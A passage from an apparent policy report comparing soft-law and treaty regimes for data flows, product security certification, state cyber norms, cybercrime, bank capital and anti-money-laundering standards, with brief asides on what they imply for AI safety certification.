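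The weak point of certification is how agents check companies. *Relational Trustworthiness for Cross Border Data Flows*, a 2024 working paper from the Brussels Privacy Hub, notes that agents have to examine only what the applicant sends them. Interviews, website scans and system inspections are optional, so an agent may never find out whether employees follow the policy. Companies also pay the agents that certify them. In 2014 TRUSTe, the first American agent, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies displaying its older privacy seals.

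Few companies have applied for certification. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that TRUSTe had certified five American companies in roughly its first year. *Industry Perspective* (Latch, 2023), a study for APEC's business advisory council, put the total at slightly more than 60 in March 2023. Nine of APEC's 21 economies had joined by then, and only five of those had an agent.

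The council's survey helps explain the low numbers. Only just over half of the respondents had heard of the scheme, and three-quarters had no difficulty moving personal data across borders, usually because they could rely on contracts or binding rules within their corporate group. One company considered certification but dropped the idea because almost no clients asked for it. The council surveyed its own and its partners' networks, so the percentages may not represent business as a whole. But it wanted the scheme to grow and had little reason to understate demand.

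### Leaving APEC

In April 2022, Canada, Japan, Korea, the Philippines, Singapore, Chinese Taipei and the United States announced a Global CBPR Forum separate from APEC. Australia and Mexico, the other two participants in APEC's CBPR scheme, had joined by the following year, JD Supra (2023) reported. Changes to that scheme required consensus among APEC's 21 members, including China and Russia, which did not take part in it, and countries outside APEC could not join. The new forum removed both obstacles. In *Global CBPRs*, Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has tracked the world's privacy laws since 2011, was sceptical and saw little difference between the new rules and the old ones.

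The forum launched its certificates in June 2025. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) reports about 100 certified companies, covering more than 2,000 entities, at launch and 30 percent growth in participation over the first nine months. That implies about 130 companies by March 2026, a small number for a scheme whose members include the United States and Japan.

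The forum now has ten members. The newest is the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own data protection law. The Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Solidifies Dubai’s Position as a Global Hub for Digital Economy* describes the centre as the first member from outside APEC. Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom are associates.

Legal recognition may matter more than membership. Bermuda, the Dubai centre, Japan and Singapore now accept the certificate as a legal basis for sending data abroad, so a retailer in Singapore can use it to send customer records to a certified American firm. Where the law doesn't recognize a certificate for this purpose, it is mainly a way for a firm to advertise its privacy practices.

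### Adequacy and the Brussels effect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. It replaced a 1995 directive and kept that law's main tool for dealing with other countries, the adequacy decision. If the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, companies can send data there without further safeguards.

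The Commission examines the country's law and its enforcement, including how police and intelligence agencies can access data and what remedies individuals have. European data protection authorities then give an opinion, and the member states vote. The Commission must review each adequacy decision at least every four years, and the EU's top court can annul it. By the end of 2025, fewer than twenty countries and territories had an adequacy decision, in some cases only for part of their economy.

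Some governments changed their rules to get an adequacy decision from the European Commission. Japan's privacy authority issued binding supplementary rules in 2018 that apply only to data from Europe, and the Commission granted Japan adequacy in January 2019. Korea's talks had stalled because its privacy authority was not independent enough. In 2020 Korea amended its law to give an independent commission the main enforcement powers, and it obtained adequacy in December 2021.

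New Zealand's case complicates the OECD's claim to influence. The OECD cites a 2010 amendment to New Zealand's privacy law, which names the Guidelines, as proof of their lasting importance. But the amendment also let the privacy commissioner stop foreign data from passing through New Zealand to countries with weak protection. New Zealand made that change to gain EU adequacy, which it received in December 2012. Although the amendment used the OECD's wording, much of the motive for it came from Europe.

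Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules beyond its borders without negotiating them. In her account, the effect requires a large market that companies cannot afford to leave, strict rules, regulators capable of enforcing them, and consumers who cannot simply move elsewhere. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to run separate versions for different markets. Those that have adapted to the EU's rules then have a reason to ask their own governments for similar ones.

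Privacy law has spread. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, found that an average of 5.4 more countries a year had passed a data privacy law since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since 1973. In MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*, Greenleaf calls the GDPR the biggest single influence on new and revised laws, but says that countries copy very different parts of it. IAPP sees the GDPR's influence in laws passed by Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India. China and Thailand belong to APEC but never joined its certification scheme.

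The European market cannot explain all of this. Most countries with privacy laws have no adequacy decision, and companies there can still receive European data under standard contract clauses, which *Relational Trustworthiness for Cross Border Data Flows* identifies as the most widely used method. CEPA, a think tank that maps GDPR-style laws, says many countries adopted them partly to keep data flowing with Europe and partly because they share its concerns. One of its examples, Albania, has to align its laws anyway because it is applying to join the EU.

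Companies also do not always apply one rule everywhere. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish subsidiary's terms to those of the American parent company, under which the GDPR would not protect them.

### A treaty with little enforcement

Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in 1981, helps separate the effect of binding law from the effect of a large market. Its core principles closely resemble the OECD's, but it creates legal duties, and countries outside Europe can join. By 2019 it had 55 parties, including Uruguay, Senegal and Mexico. It has no body of its own that can fine a party or cut off its data flows, and Russia has been a party since 2013. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, it rates high on obligation and low on delegation.

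In 2018 governments agreed on a stronger version, Convention 108+. Greenleaf (2018), in *‘Modernised’ Data Protection Convention 108 and the GDPR*, thought it could take effect as early as 2023 among the countries that had ratified it. That required 38 ratifications, which it still did not have in 2025. Governments had found it easier to agree on a stronger treaty than to get it through their own parliaments, and a soft text would have avoided the resulting delay.

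The treaty may do more as a step towards adequacy. Under the GDPR, the Commission should take membership into account, and Greenleaf expected membership to help applicants, though he was unsure whether complying with the convention would be enough. *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, which argues that Canada should consider joining, reports the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's suggestion of a "Strasbourg effect", named after the Council of Europe's seat. The EU would use the attraction of its market to spread the treaty, which is less prescriptive than the GDPR and so easier for other countries to adopt.

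### Where the two routes meet

Japan takes part in both systems, and they conflict there. A CBPR certificate does not give a company access to European data. A Japanese company that holds data from the EU cannot send it on to another country just because the recipient has a certificate. In its 2019 decision on Japan, the Commission wrote that the certificate's protections were "clearly of a lower level" than those of Japanese law with the supplementary rules.

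The voluntary rules are also moving closer to Europe's. From April 2027 the forum will increase its requirements from 50 to 57, adding procedures for assessing risks and reporting data breaches, and more accountability for sensitive data and children's data. The GDPR already has rules on all of these. The change fits the pattern Chayes and Chayes describe, in which members later strengthen a modest agreement. But it took more than a decade, and it brings the certificate closer to a standard that Europe had already set.

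In *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws*, Yang argues that voluntary soft law, with public and private bodies sharing the checking, offers a new way to bring national systems closer from the bottom up. This voluntary approach has kept very different systems in contact. The United States, which still has no general federal privacy law, works in the forum with Japan and Korea, which do. Government representatives from eighteen jurisdictions attended the forum's workshop in Peru in March 2026. These contacts may help authorities pursue a company across borders, but attendance figures do not show whether certified companies treat personal data any better.

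The European route changed more laws, mostly on Europe's terms. It also left room for politics, and *Relational Trustworthiness for Cross Border Data Flows* reports criticism that the Commission has been stricter with the United States than with Israel, Japan or the United Kingdom. Because of its large market, the United States could avoid passing a law like the GDPR and instead negotiate special arrangements for companies that promise to follow a set of privacy principles. The EU's top court struck down two of these arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A third, the Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

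The Data Privacy Framework is also the best available comparison for APEC's certificate. In both cases an American company volunteers to follow privacy principles, and the FTC can punish it for breaking its word. But joining the framework also lets the company receive European data without a special contract. More than 2,800 companies had joined by the framework's first review in October 2024, far more than APEC's certificate has attracted. Cost explains part of the gap, since companies can assess themselves under the framework instead of hiring an agent, but the gap is so large that access to the European market probably explains much of it. A voluntary certificate for AI safety would likely attract few developers unless a large buyer or regulator offered a similar benefit for holding it.

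### The United States, the European Union and China

The three largest economies still disagree about when data should cross borders. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right that must still apply when the data leaves the EU. The United States long argued for the free flow of data and is now making exceptions for national security. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes new US federal limits on sending bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern", which include China and Russia, and a separate law that restricts sales by data brokers.

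China's 2021 privacy law borrows from the GDPR, but its controls on data exports give the state a larger role. Depending on the kind and amount of data it exports, a company may need to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate. China eased the thresholds for these requirements in 2024, and its certification rules took effect in January 2026. The wording of the laws has converged, but governments remain far apart on who controls the data.

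Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports that the European Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR. Countries that copied the GDPR may have to decide whether to make the same changes.

Trade agreements repeat these differences in binding form. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, recognises APEC's certificate as a valid way to transfer data and prohibits most restrictions on transfers. RCEP, the Asian trade treaty that includes China, also prohibits its members from blocking transfers, but each member decides for itself whether a restriction is necessary, and the others cannot dispute measures it takes for its essential security. Members can therefore restrict data easily, despite the treaty's binding wording. The EU's 2024 protocol with Japan bars rules that force companies to keep data within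 the country, while preserving each side's right to protect privacy.

The United States has become less consistent on data flows. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for binding rules on them in talks at the WTO, and the text that most of the other participants settled on in July 2024 contained no such rules. But in a tariff deal announced in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as providing adequate protection under Indonesian law. The United States used access to its market to obtain an adequacy finding without passing a general privacy law.

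## Cybersecurity: product certification and rules for state conduct

Governments have tried soft agreements on two cybersecurity problems: accepting one another's security tests of products, and stopping governments from hacking one another's power grids and companies. Many of the same states take part in both efforts. The work on product tests has gone much better, although most APEC regulators would not accept foreign tests even for simple products such as kettles.

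### Certifying products

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It lets a ministry that can't check a firewall's security itself rely on a laboratory's tests. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which is not legally binding, governments accept one another's certificates. The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria portal's *News and Events*. About half run schemes that issue certificates, and the rest only accept them.

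Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the certification process from experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory. The vendor first writes a "security target", which lists the parts of the product the laboratory will examine and the vendor's claims about them. The vendor may have to follow a "protection profile", a standard list of requirements for a product category such as firewalls. The laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, sets up the product using the vendor's manual and tests each claim. It also searches public sources for known flaws and tries to exploit what it finds. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

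Many certificates carry an assurance level from 1 to 7, which measures how closely the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. At higher levels, the vendor must hand over more of its design and the laboratory tests the product more thoroughly, but only against the claims in the security target. One version of Windows earned level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

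Before 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. *Common Criteria* (2011), an industry discussion paper, describes how that recognition was eroding. Vendors increasingly relied on their own security targets, which let them set very specific limits on what the laboratory would examine, and laboratories were reaching inconsistent results.

The CCRA Management Committee agreed on a remedy in its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Agencies, vendors and laboratories would write "collaborative" protection profiles together, so that evaluations would be repeatable and comparable. Members would recognise certificates based on those profiles, and other certificates only up to level 2. Two nations objected to the cap, but it became part of the revised arrangement in September 2014. The cap makes sense if a deeper evaluation depends more on the evaluator's judgement, which a foreign buyer cannot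 check.

The cap affects many products. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) found that level 4 with some additions was the most common rating. Other members need to recognise such a certificate only up to level 2, unless it follows a collaborative profile. European governments continued to recognise higher levels among themselves under a separate agreement, and the European Union has since created its own Common Criteria scheme by regulation.

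It is less clear how much the certificates improve security. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched certified products to an American database of publicly known vulnerabilities. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws, with a rank correlation of −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. But assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of flaws (−0.02). Different kinds of product also tend to be certified at different levels, so the level may not be what made the flaws less severe.

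Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of these calculations because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database. But smart cards had one of the worst failures. In 2017 researchers showed that attackers could work out the secret keys of certain chips certified at a high level, including those in Estonian identity cards. An incident memo went to every EU member that June, but it named a company that built products on the chips rather than the chips' manufacturer. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in September, close to an election in which people could vote online with the cards.

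A certificate also covers only one version of a product in one configuration. Patel points out that when the vendor releases a security patch, customers can either install it and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. Schemes have procedures for extending certificates to minor updates, but these are slower than attackers. A frontier AI model that its developer changes every few weeks would fit badly into this system.

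In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson (2020) called the world of such certification schemes "moribund" and argued that certificates had ended up shielding people from liability. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, citing limited demand, though it still accepts those of other members. Five countries joined the arrangement between December 2024 and August 2025, but only to accept certificates, which requires much less of them than issuing them.

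The arrangement has still achieved far more recognition than APEC did for electrical goods. One reason is that governments buy the products as well as regulate them. The United States requires certified products in its national security systems, so vendors that want to supply those systems have to get their products certified, even though no treaty obliges them to.

### Labels for connected devices

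Recognition has also spread, on a smaller scale, for cheap consumer devices such as smart cameras and speakers. It is based on EN 303 645, a voluntary standard that the European standards body ETSI published in 2020. Its 13 main provisions include a ban on default passwords shared by every unit and a requirement to give people a way to report flaws. Consumer Reports' *Interpreting IoT Labels from Around the Globe* describes how countries adopted these provisions as the criteria for their own security labels.

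Singapore has been the most active in getting others to accept its label, which has four levels. In October 2024 it signed mutual recognition arrangements with Germany and South Korea, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024). Singapore now treats a German label as level 2, and Germany accepts Singaporean labels of level 2 and above. Singapore and Japan agreed on recognition in 2026.

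The arrangement with the United Kingdom connects a voluntary label to a binding law. Britain published a voluntary code for device makers in 2018, and EN 303 645 built on it. Three of the basic requirements have been law in Britain since April 2024, with fines for breaches. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore explains that from January 2026, a device with any level of Singapore's label counts as meeting the British law. A device that meets the British law gets only a simpler application for the lowest level of Singapore's label.

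These deals probably came more easily than APEC's because the cybersecurity agencies that sign them also run the labels, and because the deals require little more than a baseline. They are also easy to end, since a voluntary scheme can close without anyone breaking a promise. Finland closed its label scheme, and its arrangement with Singapore ended on 1 August 2025.

### Eleven norms for states

Governments have negotiated rules for their own conduct online for longer, but have achieved much less. In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus on eleven voluntary norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists them as items (a) to (k), shortened here.

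| Norm | States should ... |
|---|---|
| (a) | cooperate to make the use of information technology more stable and secure |
| (b) | consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attributing it |
| (c) | not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| (d) | consider how to cooperate against terrorist and criminal use |
| (e) | respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression |
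| (f) | not damage critical infrastructure |
| (g) | protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
| (j) | encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies |
| (k) | not harm other states' emergency response teams or use their own for attacks |

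Under norm (f), the most important restraint, a state should not conduct or support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use and operation. But the norm applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it mostly repeats an existing prohibition. The experts also left each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical.

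The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on members to be guided by it, as UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) recounts. The next expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The Assembly then set up two parallel bodies, another expert group and an open-ended working group, proposed by Russia, that any member could join. Both issued consensus reports in 2021, through which all UN members reaffirmed the eleven norms.

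A second open-ended working group met from 2021 until July 2025. Its main result was an agreement to continue the talks in a permanent body, although Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts this as an achievement after so many temporary ones. The new body, the Global Mechanism, covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with less capacity, and will hold a review conference every five years.

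The Global Mechanism started slowly. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that Iran and Russia asked for changes to the proposed agenda at the March 2026 session, and that the meeting ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help run the discussions. Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that follows internet policy, warned that progress would slow if members took consensus to mean unanimity.

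The first full session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July. Russia used it to press for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. The mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December. Eleven years after the experts agreed on the norms, states have a permanent forum for discussing them but still no way to judge whether a state has broken one.

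### Attacks after the norms

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, disrupting shipping, drug production and hospitals. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States blamed Russian military intelligence for all three attacks. Russia, whose expert had agreed to the norms, denied responsibility.

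If the attributions are right, these operations are the kind of conduct that norm (f) was meant to prevent. They may also have broken existing international law, which the 2015 experts agreed applies online, including the duty not to intervene in other states' affairs. So a lack of binding rules cannot be the whole explanation.

Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group, is a harder case because the norm has no clear rule about preparing to disrupt services. In February 2024 the United States and its allies reported that the group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis, which China denied. A government could argue that hackers who have only waited inside the networks have not breached the norm, because they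 have damaged nothing. American newspapers reported in 2019 that the United States had planted code in Russia's power grid too.

The norms may have discouraged some attacks, but this is hard to check because there is no record of operations that governments considered and dropped. The norms also let a victim cite a text that the accused state has endorsed. But the best-known cases give little reason to think they restrained a government with a strong motive to attack.

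### Why attribution matters so much

A victim has to notice an intrusion, trace it to a group of hackers, and then connect the group to a government. Hackers route their attacks through computers in other countries, borrow one another's tools and sometimes plant false clues. The best evidence often comes from spying, and the victim may not want to reveal it. The accused government can call the charge fabricated, as Russia and China regularly do, and no court or inspectorate is responsible for deciding who is right.

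The 2015 experts acknowledged this difficulty in their report, agreeing that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". This protects states from false accusations, but guilty states can also use it to dismiss accurate ones as unsubstantiated.

In a cooperation game, the penalty needed to deter a breach grows as the chance of an accepted accusation falls. Suppose victims notice half of all breaches, trace half of those to a government, and convince other states in half of the cases they trace. Only one breach in eight then leads to an accepted accusation, so the penalty has to be eight times as large as it would be if everyone saw every breach.

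Delays in assigning blame further weaken enforcement of the rules for state conduct. Ukraine blamed Russia for the 2015 blackout within days, but American prosecutors did not charge Russian officers until October 2020. Britain and the United States took about eight months to blame Russia formally for NotPetya. After such delays, an operation may have served its purpose, and other governments have less reason to damage relations over it. A binding treaty would have the same weakness unless it also created a trusted way to establish the facts.

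### The promise not to steal commercial secrets

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. G20 leaders endorsed the same rule that November. The rule did not cover ordinary spying, so stealing an American AI company's model weights for a Chinese competitor would break the promise, but stealing them for military intelligence might not.

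The main count of the attacks that followed comes from FireEye, an American security company that sold protection against them. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. The company observed more than 70 intrusions by these groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. CIO's article *FireEye* reported that 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

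The voluntary promise may not explain this large decline, which started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise was made. The totals also include intrusions into public bodies, which the promise did not cover. There are several competing explanations for the decline.

The United States had been raising the penalties for getting caught. In 2013 Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly identified a Chinese military unit as the source of a long industrial espionage campaign, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing economic sanctions. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that intrusions fell most sharply in the run-up to the agreement, when the threat of sanctions was new. China may have made its promise in order to avoid sanctions, in which case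 the promise and the threat both contributed to the decline, and we cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed.

China was also reorganising its armed forces and bringing their hacking under central control. That could have ended freelance theft by officers working for local companies, even without American pressure. The formal reorganisation only began around the end of 2015, after much of the decline, but Xi's campaign against corruption in the armed forces was already under way. FireEye thought both the reforms and American pressure had contributed to the decline.

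The apparent lull may also have occurred because the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and some of the work may have moved from the military to more careful groups linked to China's civilian intelligence service. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two members of one such group. They alleged that since about 2014 it had been hacking companies through the firms that managed their computer systems, which would mean that at least some theft continued during the lull. American officials said that China had broken its promise.

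The drop was so large that concealment may not explain all of it. Chinese commercial hacking most likely did fall for a while, probably more because of the sanctions threat and the reorganisation than because of the text of the promise. The promise did give both governments a clear line between commercial theft and other spying, which the UN norms lack. But compliance depended on continued pressure, which became harder to apply once the hackers were less visible.

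### Two binding treaties on cybercrime

States have accepted binding rules on computer crime, but those rules don't cover product security or state conduct. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan. Parties must make it a crime to break into computers, interfere with data or commit fraud online. They must also give police powers to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. Russia and China never joined.

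Suppose a gang in one member country locks a hospital's files in another and demands a ransom. The hospital's government can ask the gang's country to preserve the gang's data before it is deleted, and then to hand over the evidence. This is of little use if the gang works for the government receiving the request. A party can refuse help that it considers harmful to its sovereignty or security, and the convention does not directly restrain a state's own military or intelligence operations.

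The United Nations adopted a broader convention in December 2024, after five years of negotiations. It covers many of the same crimes, adds offences such as the sexual exploitation of children online, and creates a 24-hour network of contacts. Governments can also use it to share electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Human rights groups fear that authoritarian governments will use those powers to pursue critics.

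Seventy-two states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. The United States did not sign, and the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the treaty. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and Viet Nam's in April 2026 was the third, as Việt Nam News reported in *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*.

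Neither treaty shows whether a binding version of the eleven norms would work, because both deal with criminals whom governments are willing to pursue. In 2014 the United States charged the five Chinese officers with ordinary crimes under American law, including computer fraud. The Christian Science Monitor noted two years later that none of them had appeared in an American court. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and even with one it would have had little reason to hand over its own officers.

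## Finance: bank capital rules and money-laundering standards

Unlike state hacking operations, banking regulations are public, so other countries' officials can check them line by line. Two bodies organise such checks and publish the results. The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks should hold, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. Neither body's standards are legally binding, but most countries have rewritten their rules to follow one or both.

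### What a capital ratio measures

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other debts, and partly with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can absorb more bad loans before depositors or taxpayers have to pay.

The Basel standards divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank has $9.1 million of capital and these assets:

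| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Home loans | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Business loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 300 | | 130 |

Its ratio is 9.1/130, or 7 percent. The standards set this level for an ordinary bank's common equity, the strongest kind of capital, by adding a 2.5 percent buffer to a 4.5 percent minimum. If businesses then default on $2.6 million of loans and the bank recovers nothing, its capital falls to $6.5 million, its risk-weighted assets to $127.4 million, and its ratio to 5.1 percent. The bank still meets the minimum, but it has to limit dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer.

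The risk weights matter as much as the percentage. Supervisors let some large banks estimate risk with their own models. If this bank estimated its risk-weighted assets at $80 million, its ratio would rise from 7 to 11.4 percent without any extra capital. The newest standards therefore include an "output floor", which prevents the modelled total from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. For this bank the floor is $94.25 million, which would lower the ratio to 9.7 percent.

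Setting bank capital rules is partly a cooperation problem. Banks generally find capital more expensive than debt, so a country that requires less capital gives its own banks an advantage over foreign rivals, and if those banks fail, the damage can spread abroad. But the country bears much of the cost of its own bank failures so, unlike a player in a pure racing game, it has a reason to be fairly strict even when others are not.

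### From Basel to national law

Central bank governors from the main Western economies and Japan created the Basel Committee in 1974. It now covers 28 jurisdictions with 90 percent of the world's banking assets, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) states that the Committee's decisions "have no legal force".

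The members agree on a standard by consensus, and their governors and heads of supervision endorse it. The agreement is not legally binding, but each jurisdiction turns the standard into binding law for its banks in its own way. In the European Union, the Parliament and the member states pass legislation. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies publish a proposal, take comments and vote on a final rule. If a bank then falls short, its own supervisor can restrict its business.

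Since 2012 the Basel Committee has also checked whether members' rules match what they agreed. Its *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that starts about a year before an assessment is published. The regulators under review first assess themselves. Experts from other members then compare the national rules with the Basel text line by line and use data from a sample of banks to estimate how much each deviation matters. The sample normally covers at least 60 percent of the relevant banking assets.

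The experts show the regulators their draft and its provisional grades. The regulators then have until a cut-off date, nearly three months before publication, to change their rules and avoid an embarrassing grade. A separate team reviews the report before the Committee approves and publishes it.

The Basel Committee grades bank capital rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) rated eight of 14 components compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant, and graded the EU materially non-compliant overall. The United States had two materially non-compliant components out of 13. It got a better overall grade, Reuters (2014) reported, because the Committee thought the US deviations had little effect on financial stability and gave American banks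 no big advantage.

One of the EU's deviations was a discount on loans to small businesses, which let banks multiply the usual weight by about 0.76. If all the business loans in the example qualified, the bank's risk-weighted assets would fall to about $106 million and its ratio would rise to 8.6 percent, with the same loans and capital. The European Commission replied, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, that legislators had introduced the discount deliberately so that small firms could still get credit. The EU has kept the discount, although Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued that better compliance was in the EU's long-term interest.

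Elsewhere peer review seems to have worked better. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that national authorities had addressed most of the 98 flaws the Committee had identified. Some authorities might have acted without a published grade, but it is unlikely that so many would have found and fixed the same discrepancies on their own. The EU's discount suggests that while regulators will correct a technical rule to please their peers, a legislature that made an exception on purpose can accept a bad grade.

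The assessors look only at the rules, not at how well supervisors apply them or whether a particular bank has enough capital. Switzerland's rules got a good grade in 2013. At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse reported a common equity ratio of about 14 percent, twice the 7 percent in the example. Less than three months later, the Swiss authorities had to arrange its sale to a rival.

Common equity at large international banks rose from about 7 percent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to more than 13 percent by the early 2020s. The financial crisis would have led investors and governments to demand more capital anyway, so the Committee was not responsible for the whole increase. But the Committee gave them a common measure, and few regulators would have raised requirements so far without knowing that others were doing the same.

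### The last part of Basel III

The Committee agreed the Basel III standards after the 2008 crisis. The final part, which includes the output floor, dates from 2017, and members were supposed to apply it from January 2023. The Basel Committee (2026) reports that by 30 September 2026 three-quarters of its members had published all the rules, but only 47 percent had put them all into effect. The new credit risk rules were in force in about 85 percent of jurisdictions, and the market risk rules, which cover losses on trading, in just over 40 percent.

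A year earlier, only about a third of members had finished, and India and Turkey were furthest behind, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025). The Committee expects nearly all members to apply the standards by April 2027, more than four years late. The Committee's percentages exclude Russia, which has not updated its information since 2021. They also count jurisdictions rather than assets, so the United States and Argentina have equal weight.

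American regulators have moved furthest from their original plan. Their 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements for the affected banking groups by 16 percent, and banks fought it hard. A revised version in 2024 would have raised them by 9 percent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

In March 2026 the regulators started again with a proposal that would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by 2.4 percent (Politico, cited in Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal*, 2026). Together with other recent changes, it would cut required core capital by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the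 Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

A country can cut its capital requirements and still comply with Basel III, which sets only a minimum. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) notes a growing perception that the American rules had gone well beyond the international standard. But if the Federal Reserve adopts the new rules, the United States will count as having implemented a package meant to strengthen banks while requiring its own banks to hold less capital. The Committee's published timetable suggests that neither the United States nor the EU will be graded on the new risk weights until 2029.

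The American delay slowed the other members, though none of them abandoned the package. Most of it has applied in the EU since January 2025, but the EU postponed the market risk rules to 2027 so that its banks would not face them before American banks did. The Bank of England also delayed several times, the last time partly to see what Washington would do, and published its final rules in January 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Countries behave this way when they are willing to restrain themselves only if their main rival does too.

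### Forty recommendations and two lists

The G7 leaders set up the FATF in Paris in 1989. According to the FATF (2026), it has about 40 members and, with its regional partner bodies, covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Its standards are 40 recommendations for national law and practice. Under these standards, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets, supervise banks and help foreign investigators.

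Suppose a company registered abroad wants to deposit $500,000. Under laws that follow the recommendations, the bank has to find out who really owns the company, understand the purpose of the account and keep records for at least five years. If the money looks suspicious, the bank must report it to a national financial intelligence unit, which can pass the case to the police.

In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries study a country's laws, visit it and interview officials and banks. They grade its compliance with each recommendation on a four-step scale. Since 2013 they have also rated how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The members then discuss and publish the report.

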